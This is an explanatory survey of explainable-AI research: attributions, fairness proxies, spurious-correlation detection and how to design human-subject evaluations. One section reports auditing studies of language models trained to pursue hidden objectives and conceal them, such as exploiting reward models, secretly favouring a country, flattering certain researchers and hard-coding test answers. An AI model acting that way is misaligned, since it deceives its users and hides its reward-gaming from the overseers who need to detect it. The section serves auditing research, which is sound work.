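A model uses a protected attribute if changing only that attribute can change its output. An attribution that gives sex a non-zero contribution would reveal this, and so would a counterfactual such as "as a man, you would have received the loan". But most counterfactuals for individual people would not mention the attribute. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict reoffending from the public data on COMPAS, with race as one of five inputs. Changing a defendant's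 race reversed the prediction in 23 test cases and left it unchanged in 992. An auditor who read counterfactuals for a random 50 of these defendants would have almost a one in three chance of seeing no reversal. Race still shifted every defendant's estimated risk, so an attribution could have shown its influence for any of them, provided the reference input did not have the same race as the defendant.

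Unequal outcomes between groups, like the gap between men's and women's average loan scores, are visible only across many decisions. There are also several ways to define them. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who qualify, such as applicants who would repay. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, note that when fewer members of one group qualify, a lender can reach demographic parity by approving unqualified people from that group. Some definitions also exclude each other. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* gives the example of predictive parity, under which an approval means the same chance of repayment in every group, and equalised odds, under which every group has the same error rates. Someone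 has to choose between them, and no explanation of the model can determine which to use.

A spurious correlation is harder to define in advance, because it can involve almost any feature. An explanation would have to show the pattern, and the reader would have to recognise that it has no proper connection with the label, which can take expertise. A patient's ID number is obviously not a symptom, but it may take a radiologist to judge whether a bright patch on an X-ray is a sign of disease.

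### A model that never sees the group

Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who lives in one district and refuses everyone else. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants live in that district, compared with 30 of 100 in group B. Group membership is not an input to the model. If an explanation includes group membership, it will show a contribution of zero, because changing an applicant's group would not change any decision.

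| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (live in the district) | 80 | 30 |
| Refused (live elsewhere) | 20 | 70 |
| Average contribution of the district | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Contribution of group membership | 0 | 0 |

The approval rates reveal the gap, since group B's rate is only 37.5 per cent of group A's. American anti-discrimination law treats anything below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact, according to Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Explanations of single decisions do not reveal the gap, because all residents of the district receive the same explanation, whichever group they belong to. The model approves 110 of 200 applicants overall, a rate of 0.55, so living in the district contributes +0.45 and living elsewhere contributes −0.55.

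The attributions become useful when averaged by group. The district's average contribution is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.55 = +0.25 in group A and 0.3 × 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.55 = −0.25 in group B. The difference of 0.50 is the entire gap in approval rates. If the model used ten features, the same calculation would show how much of the gap came from each, whereas outcome statistics would show only that the gap exists.

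Both calculations need a record of each applicant's group, which a lender may not have. Goyal and colleagues had to invent the borrowers' gender in their American loan data, because lenders in the United States are not allowed to consider gender and the data did not include it. A rule against using a protected attribute can therefore also remove the information needed to find its proxies.

Daish and colleagues describe another way to find which feature a gap comes from. They shuffle one feature's values among the applicants, run the model again and measure the gap that remains. The importance of feature j is S − (1/K) · Σ Sₖⱼ, where S is the original gap and Sₖⱼ is the gap after the k-th of K shuffles. In the example, shuffling the districts would give both groups an approval rate of about 55 per cent, so the district's importance is the full 50 points. Shuffling any other feature would leave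 the gap unchanged.

An explanation that attributes the gap to district does not show whether the gap is unfair, because it is the same whether or not district predicts repayment. If the people who live in the district are exactly those who would repay, the model approves every qualified applicant in both groups and satisfies equality of opportunity. If instead 60 people in each group would repay, spread evenly across districts, the model approves 48 of them in group A and only 18 in group B.

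Goyal and colleagues tested whether people notice proxies. Their 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model. The model favoured men, predicting that three of every five would repay on time, compared with two of every five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which served as a proxy because several of the universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a bar for each feature that showed how it had influenced the prediction.

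The bars made participants more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the profiles included gender, but made no significant difference when the profiles included only the university. In both cases, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women, so noticing the bias did not lead them to correct it. Their decisions also became more accurate, but the accuracy score partly measured agreement with the bias, because the researchers had built the data so that women were late more often, to imitate a biased history.

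After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 80 per cent test. They also told some participants which universities were associated with women. Without explanations, participants in the university condition who learned both facts rated the model as less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. With explanations, disclosure improved their ratings and their decisions. This makes sense because the bars showed that the model counted a women's college against an applicant, and the disclosure explained why that mattered. Because everyone received some disclosure at the same point, practice may account for part of the improvement.

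### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Explanations have exposed some spurious correlations. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used heatmaps to find evidence that another classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data had the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse, which confirmed that it was using the tag.

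These cases show that an explanation can reveal a fault, but not how often a person who suspects nothing would find one. A 2020 study by Adebayo and others found that some attributions could detect a spurious signal that was known in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then tested the harder case, in which the signal is not known in advance. Using a design like the known-answer tests of faithfulness, they planted a signal in the training pictures of one class, for example by putting a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty. For other models, the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

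To check whether a model relied on the signal, the researchers added the signal to pictures the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85 per cent of these pictures switched to the planted class, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every signal. They then compared heatmaps on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the tag in the hand X-rays.

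| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged picture: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged picture: similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged picture: similarity between the two models' heatmaps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

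The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also, somewhat less, when the model ignored it. In a test with dog breeds, gradients matched the tag better for the model that ignored it (0.76) than for the model that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to check whether the model uses it, by removing the tag and running the model again.

The last row covers pictures without the tag, which an engineer with no suspicion would probably inspect. For three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps resembled each other only weakly, so the planted signal had an effect even on these pictures. But an engineer with only one model can't make that comparison, and nothing in the heatmap of an untagged hand points to a tag. The blur was harder to detect than the tag, since no method reliably revealed it even in blurred pictures.

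Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. The first measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes only if the user thought to test for them. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps but struggled with the blur. The second ranks the training pictures by their influence on an output. When the examined picture contained the planted signal, even the blur, more of the top-ranked training pictures contained it too. This method also depends on the user, who has to choose a picture that contains the signal.

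Finally, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess a dog breed classifier. They warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated whether they would recommend using the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
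|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, and that only the concept method was effective with one, because participants rejected the spurious model only in that case. The median ratings are slightly more favourable. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and the concept method lowered the spurious model's median from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, so some participants did become doubtful. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that waited for a clear rejection would still have used the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is also more hopeful, concluding that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types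 of methods on this task.

### What people conclude about fairness

Everyone would want to remove a spurious tag once they knew of it, but people disagree about what is fair. Researchers nevertheless often claim that explanations improve fairness. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite a survey by Deck and colleagues (2023) for the criticism that many of these claims lack nuance. They add that it is often unclear what improving fairness would mean. It could mean that people judge the system's fairness correctly or that their own decisions treat groups more equally, and the experiments show that one can happen without the other.

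Dodge and colleagues asked 160 people to rate the fairness of predictions about reoffending. Some saw a model trained on the original COMPAS data, and others saw one trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce its bias against Black defendants. Each person judged six cases, including two in which the defendant's race had decided the original model's prediction. Participants rated the original model as less fair than the processed one, and these two cases as less fair than the other four. The gap between these two cases and the other four was larger when the explanation concerned the individual case than when it described the whole model.

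The clearest warning was a counterfactual that named race, such as a statement that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been white. But it lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought it was fair or had no objection, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. This pattern needs confirmation, because the effect the researchers had predicted was significant only after they accounted for these prior views. The study also showed participants the problem unusually often, since race decided a third of the cases they saw, compared with about 2 per cent of the test data.

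Schoeffer and colleagues examined decisions as well as judgements. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with help from one of two models. Both models gave the same recommendations, including stereotyped errors such as classifying female professors as teachers, but one relied on gendered words and the other on words relevant to the job. Two groups saw explanations from LIME, which highlighted the words that most influenced their model's recommendations, and a third group saw no explanations.

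People who saw highlighted gendered words rated the model as less fair and overruled it more often. They did so 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by Texas McCombs, the business school where two of the researchers worked. The extra overrides went against the stereotype, for example by labeling more women as professors, whether or not the recommendation had been wrong. Accuracy did not change, but the gap in error rates between men and women shrank. The gap grew among participants who saw job-related words, because they followed stereotyped recommendations that now looked reasonable.

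Decisions can become fairer in this sense without anyone spotting a mistake. Suppose the model labels 20 women as teachers, but 10 of them are professors. A participant who distrusts the model changes four of these labels at random, which on average corrects two errors and creates two. She is no more accurate than the model, but she overlooks 8 female professors instead of 10. Whether this is a success depends on whether the employer wants equal error rates or correct decisions about individual women. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately.

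An explanation can also distract people from a protected attribute. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8 per cent of the time. Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about the university where the model came from. A second also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and the actual results of similar candidates.

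All this information was correct, but none of it showed which features the model used. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two, and they reported more trust than the first group. Of four questions about fairness, only the one about race produced a significant difference. The first group gave the model 3.9 out of 7 and the other two gave it 4.8. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender in their written comments, more than in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out how the model made its predictions.

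The study shows that a company can make a discriminatory model look fairer without making a false statement. It does not show that feature attributions would have failed, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left them out. A one-line counterfactual for any of the Black men would have exposed the rule.

Daish and colleagues instead gave people an explanation designed to reveal unfairness, a chart showing how biased the model was, in which direction, and which features were responsible. Their 48 participants granted or denied parole to invented candidates under three conditions, in varying order. They had no help in one, a recommendation in another, and both a recommendation and the chart in the third. The gap between the shares of Black and white candidates each participant denied parole averaged 27.1 percentage points with no help, 18.8 with a recommendation and 14.4 with both.

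This apparent success may reflect the number of decisions participants made, which was 8 without help, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart. The gap is counted as positive in either direction, so chance alone produces one, and it is larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone who had no bias and tossed a coin for every candidate would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is very close to the measured figures. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but the comparison with coin tosses suggests that the chart may have done little. The recommendations and charts were simulated, so the study could not test whether people can find bias in a real model.

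### Language models with a planted objective

A language model may have an unwanted tendency that does not correspond to any input feature, such as flattering its users or favouring one country's interests. An auditor has to look for it in conversations with the model or in the network's activations. Researchers test such audits as Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps, by planting a fault and checking whether someone who has not been told what it is can find it.

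Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result does not show how much the explanations of the internals contributed.

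Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to many models and compared how much each tool helped. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3. One version secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 56 models. Their agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as successful if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

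With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as the beginning of a text for the model to continue, and showed the agent all the results. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation, partly because it rarely used the tool.

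Tools that read or change the model's activations helped less. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One tool splits the activations into features that people can interpret. With it, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. With two of the tools that generate prompts, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. Another tool pushed the activations towards honesty, which lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

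Sometimes the agent failed even when the tool provided the right clue. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the tests' expected answers into the code. The activations pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. The participants whom Adebayo and colleagues did not warn had the same difficulty.

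A person might interpret the clues better than this agent, which is a fairly small model. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than a fault that develops during ordinary training. Even so, some models were hard to audit. No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

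## How to test whether an explanation improves human judgement

Success was easy to define in the audits of language models because the researchers had planted the faults themselves. It is harder to find out whether an explanation helps a loan officer judge applicants. The result can depend on who takes part, what task they do and what comparison the researchers use.

### Three levels of evaluation

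Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task. For example, loan officers would decide on real applications with and without the explanation. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output. In a functionally-grounded evaluation, a program calculates a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as how few features it uses, without human participants.

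Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often test at the cheaper levels and assume that whatever does better there would also do better on the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, considered automated tests most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated, and they listed the links between the levels as an open problem. To study these links, they imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method and a measured result in every cell. Researchers could use the table to look for the factors that make a method succeed, but each cell would need its own experiment.

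Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the steps by which an explanation is supposed to work. The explanation provides information, the information should produce understanding, and the understanding should lead to something people want, such as better decisions. Researchers who measure only the final result rarely test whether understanding produced it. If the explanation fails, they also can't tell which step went wrong. Simpler tests can help locate the failure, even if they can't replace an experiment in which people make decisions.

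### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the assumption directly. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question for each meal and was wrong on a quarter of them. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

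In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. This is a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real one. In the other, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendation and explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the experiment.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
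| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals in the prediction task but the ingredients when they made decisions themselves. Their ratings were a poor guide to performance, because the similar meals made those who made decisions better at catching the AI's mistakes. The prediction task did not show this advantage.

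The proxy task matched the decision task in one respect, since overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either experiment. The tasks differed in more than the question asked, because people who predicted the AI's answer were also told the true fat content and earned $2 instead of $5. Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with almost the same set-up and getting the same main results. Both experiments used lay people recruited online, so they show that a prediction task can mislead, but not whether lay people's decisions are a good guide to experts'.

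Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when they make a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a third study, the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, a common way to observe how people use software. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, in which case thinking aloud changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal. This remains a suggestion because the sample was small and mostly graduate students.

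### What to compare the explanation with

An experiment can show that an explanation improves people's judgement only if it includes a comparison group that receives the same advice without the explanation. The results of Buçinca and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters.

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 46% |
| People with its recommendation only | 68% |
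| People with its recommendation and an explanation | 74% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

If the researchers had compared only people without the AI and people with explanations, they would have found an improvement of 28 percentage points, but 22 of those points came with the recommendation alone. According to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), a well-known study of SHAP made this mistake. It found that five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they had a model's predictions with explanations. Because nobody saw the predictions alone, the study provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

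In the last row of the table, people with explanations did no better than the AI alone, so accuracy by itself is no reason to involve them. A lender may still want an officer to take responsibility for the decision, but it should not then claim that the officer and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone.

Two further comparisons test the content of an explanation. The first, which is uncommon, uses an empty or random explanation, as in the experiment with the diet app. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019 and found only two that varied how faithful the explanation was. The second uses explanations written by people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call an important baseline. If even a good human explanation makes no difference, the task may leave little room for any explanation to help.

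### How often the AI is wrong, and what mistakes cost

The AI's error rate can determine which explanation appears to work better. In the experiment with meals, explanations based on similar meals helped when the AI was wrong, while those based on ingredients did slightly better when it was right, though that difference may be due to chance. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, and overall accuracy works out at 74 per cent with similar meals and 73 per cent with ingredients. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved in the same way, the figures would have been about 70 and 64 per cent. If it had been wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, ingredients would have done better, with 79 per cent against 77 per cent for similar meals.

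Researchers have good reason to include many errors, because they need enough to see how people respond. They can then weight the results to match the real error rate. This correction is imperfect, since people who see an AI fail often may become more suspicious of it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues showed how much such choices matter by redoing an earlier experiment on fraud. In the earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), professional analysts reviewed purchases from an online shop that were hard for a model to classify. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, and the researchers measured the analysts' accuracy. The analysts were much less accurate with the model's risk score than without it, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

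The new experiment used the actual fraud rate among such purchases, 15 per cent, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. This time the score raised accuracy from 76.6 to 82.2 per cent and saved nearly 30 seconds per case. Adding LIME or either of two other attribution methods produced no significant improvement, and overall the explanations slowed the analysts down. Explanations made of randomly chosen or irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address, led to similar decisions. The analysts rated the information in these explanations as much worse, but this did not make them pass more cases to the senior colleague.

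Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, in which approving a fraudulent purchase costs the shop three times its value and blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. Suppose two analysts each review 100 purchases of $100. One misses 5 frauds and blocks 15 legitimate purchases, making 20 mistakes that cost the shop $2,700. The other misses 8 frauds and blocks 8 legitimate purchases, making only 16 mistakes, but these cost $3,040. In the experiment, LIME had the highest accuracy of all the conditions, 83.2 per cent, but also the largest loss, 11.6 per cent of the possible revenue compared with 8.9 per cent for the score alone. Neither difference between LIME and the score alone was significant.

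The explanations in this experiment may still have been useful. It had only three analysts, who all went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may have affected the comparison. With 500 purchases per condition, a simple test would reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about 7 percentage points or more. The researchers also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change made the earlier benefit disappear.

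### The order of events, feedback and the people involved

Researchers also have to choose whether people decide before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance in their review asked for a first decision, which RAIR and RSR both require. But asking for one can change behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made their best final decisions when they had to give an answer before seeing the AI's. In the experiments on the prices of flats, showing the model's numbers no longer had a harmful effect when people estimated the prices first. Testing only with a first decision might therefore miss a harm that would occur at a lender whose officers see the score as soon as they open an application.

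RAIR and RSR require known right answers, and according to *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), so does any experiment that evaluates how well people decide. If a lender therefore builds its test from applications it once approved, because it knows how those loans turned out, good applicants will be more common in the test than in the officers' daily work. That may change the result, as it did with fraud.

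If participants learn the right answer after each decision, they can find out how reliable the AI is regardless of the explanation. Loan officers wait months or years for this feedback. In the speed-dating experiment, seeing outcomes made people follow the AI more, while the explanations had no reliable effect. If only the group with explanations gets feedback, the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the explanations. Giving feedback to both groups avoids this problem, but participants may then learn less from the explanations than they would at work.

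Stakes affect how much effort people make. Raees and Papangelis report that people rely on wrong advice less when getting the right answer matters enough to justify checking. Many of the studies in the review by Sperrle and colleagues concerned recommendations or social media feeds, where a mistake does little harm. A loan officer who is held responsible for bad loans might read an explanation that participants in such a study ignore. But loan officers also work under time pressure, and Buçinca and colleagues note that people avoid effortful thinking even when they make medical diagnoses.

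Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and nearly half used tasks irrelevant to the participants' expertise. This could bias the results in either direction. A novice may learn from an explanation what an officer already knows, or may miss an absurd reason that an officer would spot at once.

Seven of the experiments also simulated the AI. This lets researchers control when it errs and what it outputs, but a real model may make different mistakes. For example, the researchers may have written an obviously wrong attribution for a wrong output, when a real model's attribution might look normal.

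### How many people are enough

The 22 experiments had 309 participants on average, with a standard deviation of 274. Not all of them tested explanations, but the average indicates the usual sample size in this kind of research. Whether that many participants is enough depends on the size of the effect, which researchers often express as a standardised mean difference (SMD), the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

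Suppose an explanation has an SMD of 0.09. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this means an improvement of 0.9 points. That is small, but it amounts to 900 more right decisions in 100,000 applications. A common standard is to recruit enough people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, called 80 per cent power, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people per group is

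n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / SMD² ≈ 15.7 / SMD².

Detecting an SMD of 0.09 therefore requires about 1,940 people per group. With 309 people split between two groups, the smallest effect researchers can detect with the same power is about 0.32, more than three times as large.

An experiment of average size would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting an SMD of 0.09. To be statistically significant, an estimated improvement would have to be at least 0.22, about two and a half times the true effect. A result that is not significant is weak evidence about whether the explanation helped, unless the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out a useful effect.

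A study needs fewer people if each person makes several decisions. If it needs n people per group when each makes one decision, it needs n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m when each makes m decisions, where ρ is the correlation between any two decisions by the same person. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the number falls from 1,940 to about 280 per group. Adding more decisions per person cannot reduce it below 194, because people differ from one another.

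This saving applies only if the SMD of 0.09 refers to single decisions, where it equals about 4 percentage points at an accuracy of 70 per cent. If it refers to each person's average score, as in the example of 0.9 points, the calculation already accounts for the repeated decisions, and the required number remains 1,940.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants further by having each person work both with and without explanations. If people's average scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, about 970 participants are enough to detect a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.09. Researchers must vary the order of the conditions so that they don't mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the explanation.

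Treating one person's repeated decisions as if they came from different people makes a result look more certain than it is. Buçinca and colleagues compared 65 people who saw explanations with 19 who saw only the recommendation. They reported that the first group answered 74 per cent correctly and the second 68 per cent, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Their test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, which means it treats the answers from these 84 people as 2,016 independent observations. If each person's answers had a correlation of just 0.05, the p-value would rise to roughly 0.12. Their comparison of the two kinds of explanation avoids this problem because it counts each person once.

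### What an ideal user could gain

Even a large experiment leaves open whether an improvement of 4 percentage points is good or bad. It might be all that was possible, or a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating the possible gain first. Their ideal user knows how often each outcome follows each kind of information, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. If V is the information, a the action, s the true state of the world and u(a, s) the value of taking that action in that state, the ideal user's expected result is

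R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ].

The user finds the best action for each piece of information, and R(V) is the average result over all cases. Without information about the case, the user has to take the same action every time. The difference between the two average results is the most that anyone could gain from the information.

A lender's records might show the following for 100 applicants, with each right decision worth one point.

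| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Ideal decision | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, no arrears | 40 | 36 | Approve | 36 |
| Steady income, in arrears | 20 | 12 | Approve | 12 |
| No steady income, no arrears | 20 | 8 | Refuse | 12 |
| No steady income, in arrears | 20 | 4 | Refuse | 16 |

Sixty applicants would repay, so someone who knew nothing else would approve everyone and be right 60 times. The ideal user is right 76 times, so the possible gain is 16 more correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this gain the theoretic value of explanation.

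Now suppose the officers see each application and the model's score, but approve everyone without arrears and refuse everyone else. They are right 68 times (36 + 8 + 8 + 16). An explanation can therefore add at most 8 of the 16 points. Guo and colleagues call this maximum the human-complementary value. In an experiment, half of the officers notice from an explanation that income matters more and switch to the ideal rule. The average across all officers rises to 72, so the behavioural value, meaning the effect on real users, is 4 points, half of the possible gain.

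If the officers had already been right 75 times, no explanation could have added more than one point, and a lender could have skipped the experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, to find out how much their judgement could improve.

A serious objection to the proposal by Guo and colleagues is that it measures the value of explanations with a user who does not need them. A method like LIME computes its explanation from the input and the model's output, and Guo and colleagues themselves prove that an ideal user who has both gains nothing from the explanation. In the example, someone who knows that an applicant has a steady income and no arrears also knows that 36 of 40 such applicants repay, and no explanation of the score changes that number.

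Guo and colleagues reply that real people, unlike the ideal user, may overlook part of the information, as the officers did with income, or understand it and still choose badly. An explanation can help with both problems, and the ideal user's result shows how much it could help. The sentence "the model relied mainly on income" would be the same for every applicant, so by itself it doesn't indicate who will repay. It could still change the decisions of officers who had looked only at arrears.

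The reply is convincing, but it means the calculation can't show which explanation method is best, because the possible gain depends on the task and not on the explanation. Guo and colleagues also calculate what an ideal user could learn from each explanation alone, but warn that ranking explanations this way may not match their effects on people.

They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to recognise fake hotel reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted.

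In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, and those written by experts did no better. Guo and colleagues calculate that the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already captured. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how the same explanations would work on a harder task.

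The benchmark is difficult to calculate for texts and images. Every review, for example, is different, so an ideal user who had seen the data could remember the right answer to each one. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews and checking the result on cases they had set aside. Real readers see details that the groups leave out, so the benchmark may be too low. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend showing participants the same simplified information that the benchmark uses, which makes the comparison fairer but the task less realistic.

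### Simulated users

If recruiting thousands of people is too expensive, researchers can replace them with a program. Guo and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Chen and others that measures how accurately a program can predict the right answer from the information in the explanations. This can show that an explanation lacks the necessary information. But the score would not rise for the sentence about income, or for a general warning that the model is often wrong, although either could improve an officer's decisions.

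A language model can act as a more realistic user, because it can read the same application and explanation as an officer. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B between one and five features of another model's internal activity and asked it to judge whether that model had learned from toxic comments. One or two features did not help, while five raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. The ideal user's gain stopped growing after three features, so Qwen3-14B was not making full use of them, though this does not show whether human auditors would do the same.

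Language models may respond to explanations differently from people. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people often avoid the effort of examining an explanation, but a language model processes every word it receives. It may therefore behave more like people in a prediction task, who cannot skip the explanation. It may also have learned the answers already if the test cases were in its training data. The choice of model matters too, since the self-explanations that Karvonen and colleagues trained helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

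Running the simulation ten thousand times can show precisely how one language model responds to an explanation, but not how much people's responses differ from the model's. Researchers would have to give people and the model the same tasks and check whether the explanations change their decisions in the same way. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows how such a comparison could be made. It takes the answers that 382 people gave in four earlier experiments on judging probabilities, and compares both these and ChatGPT's answers with the decisions of an ideal user.

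Until a similar check succeeds for explanations, simulated users are most useful for preparing an experiment. They can reveal that an explanation gives away the answer, that the instructions are unclear or that a task is too easy. A lender could use them to narrow twenty versions of an explanation to three, then test those three with its loan officers. There is some risk of discarding a version that would have worked for the officers.

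## What experiments on human decisions have found

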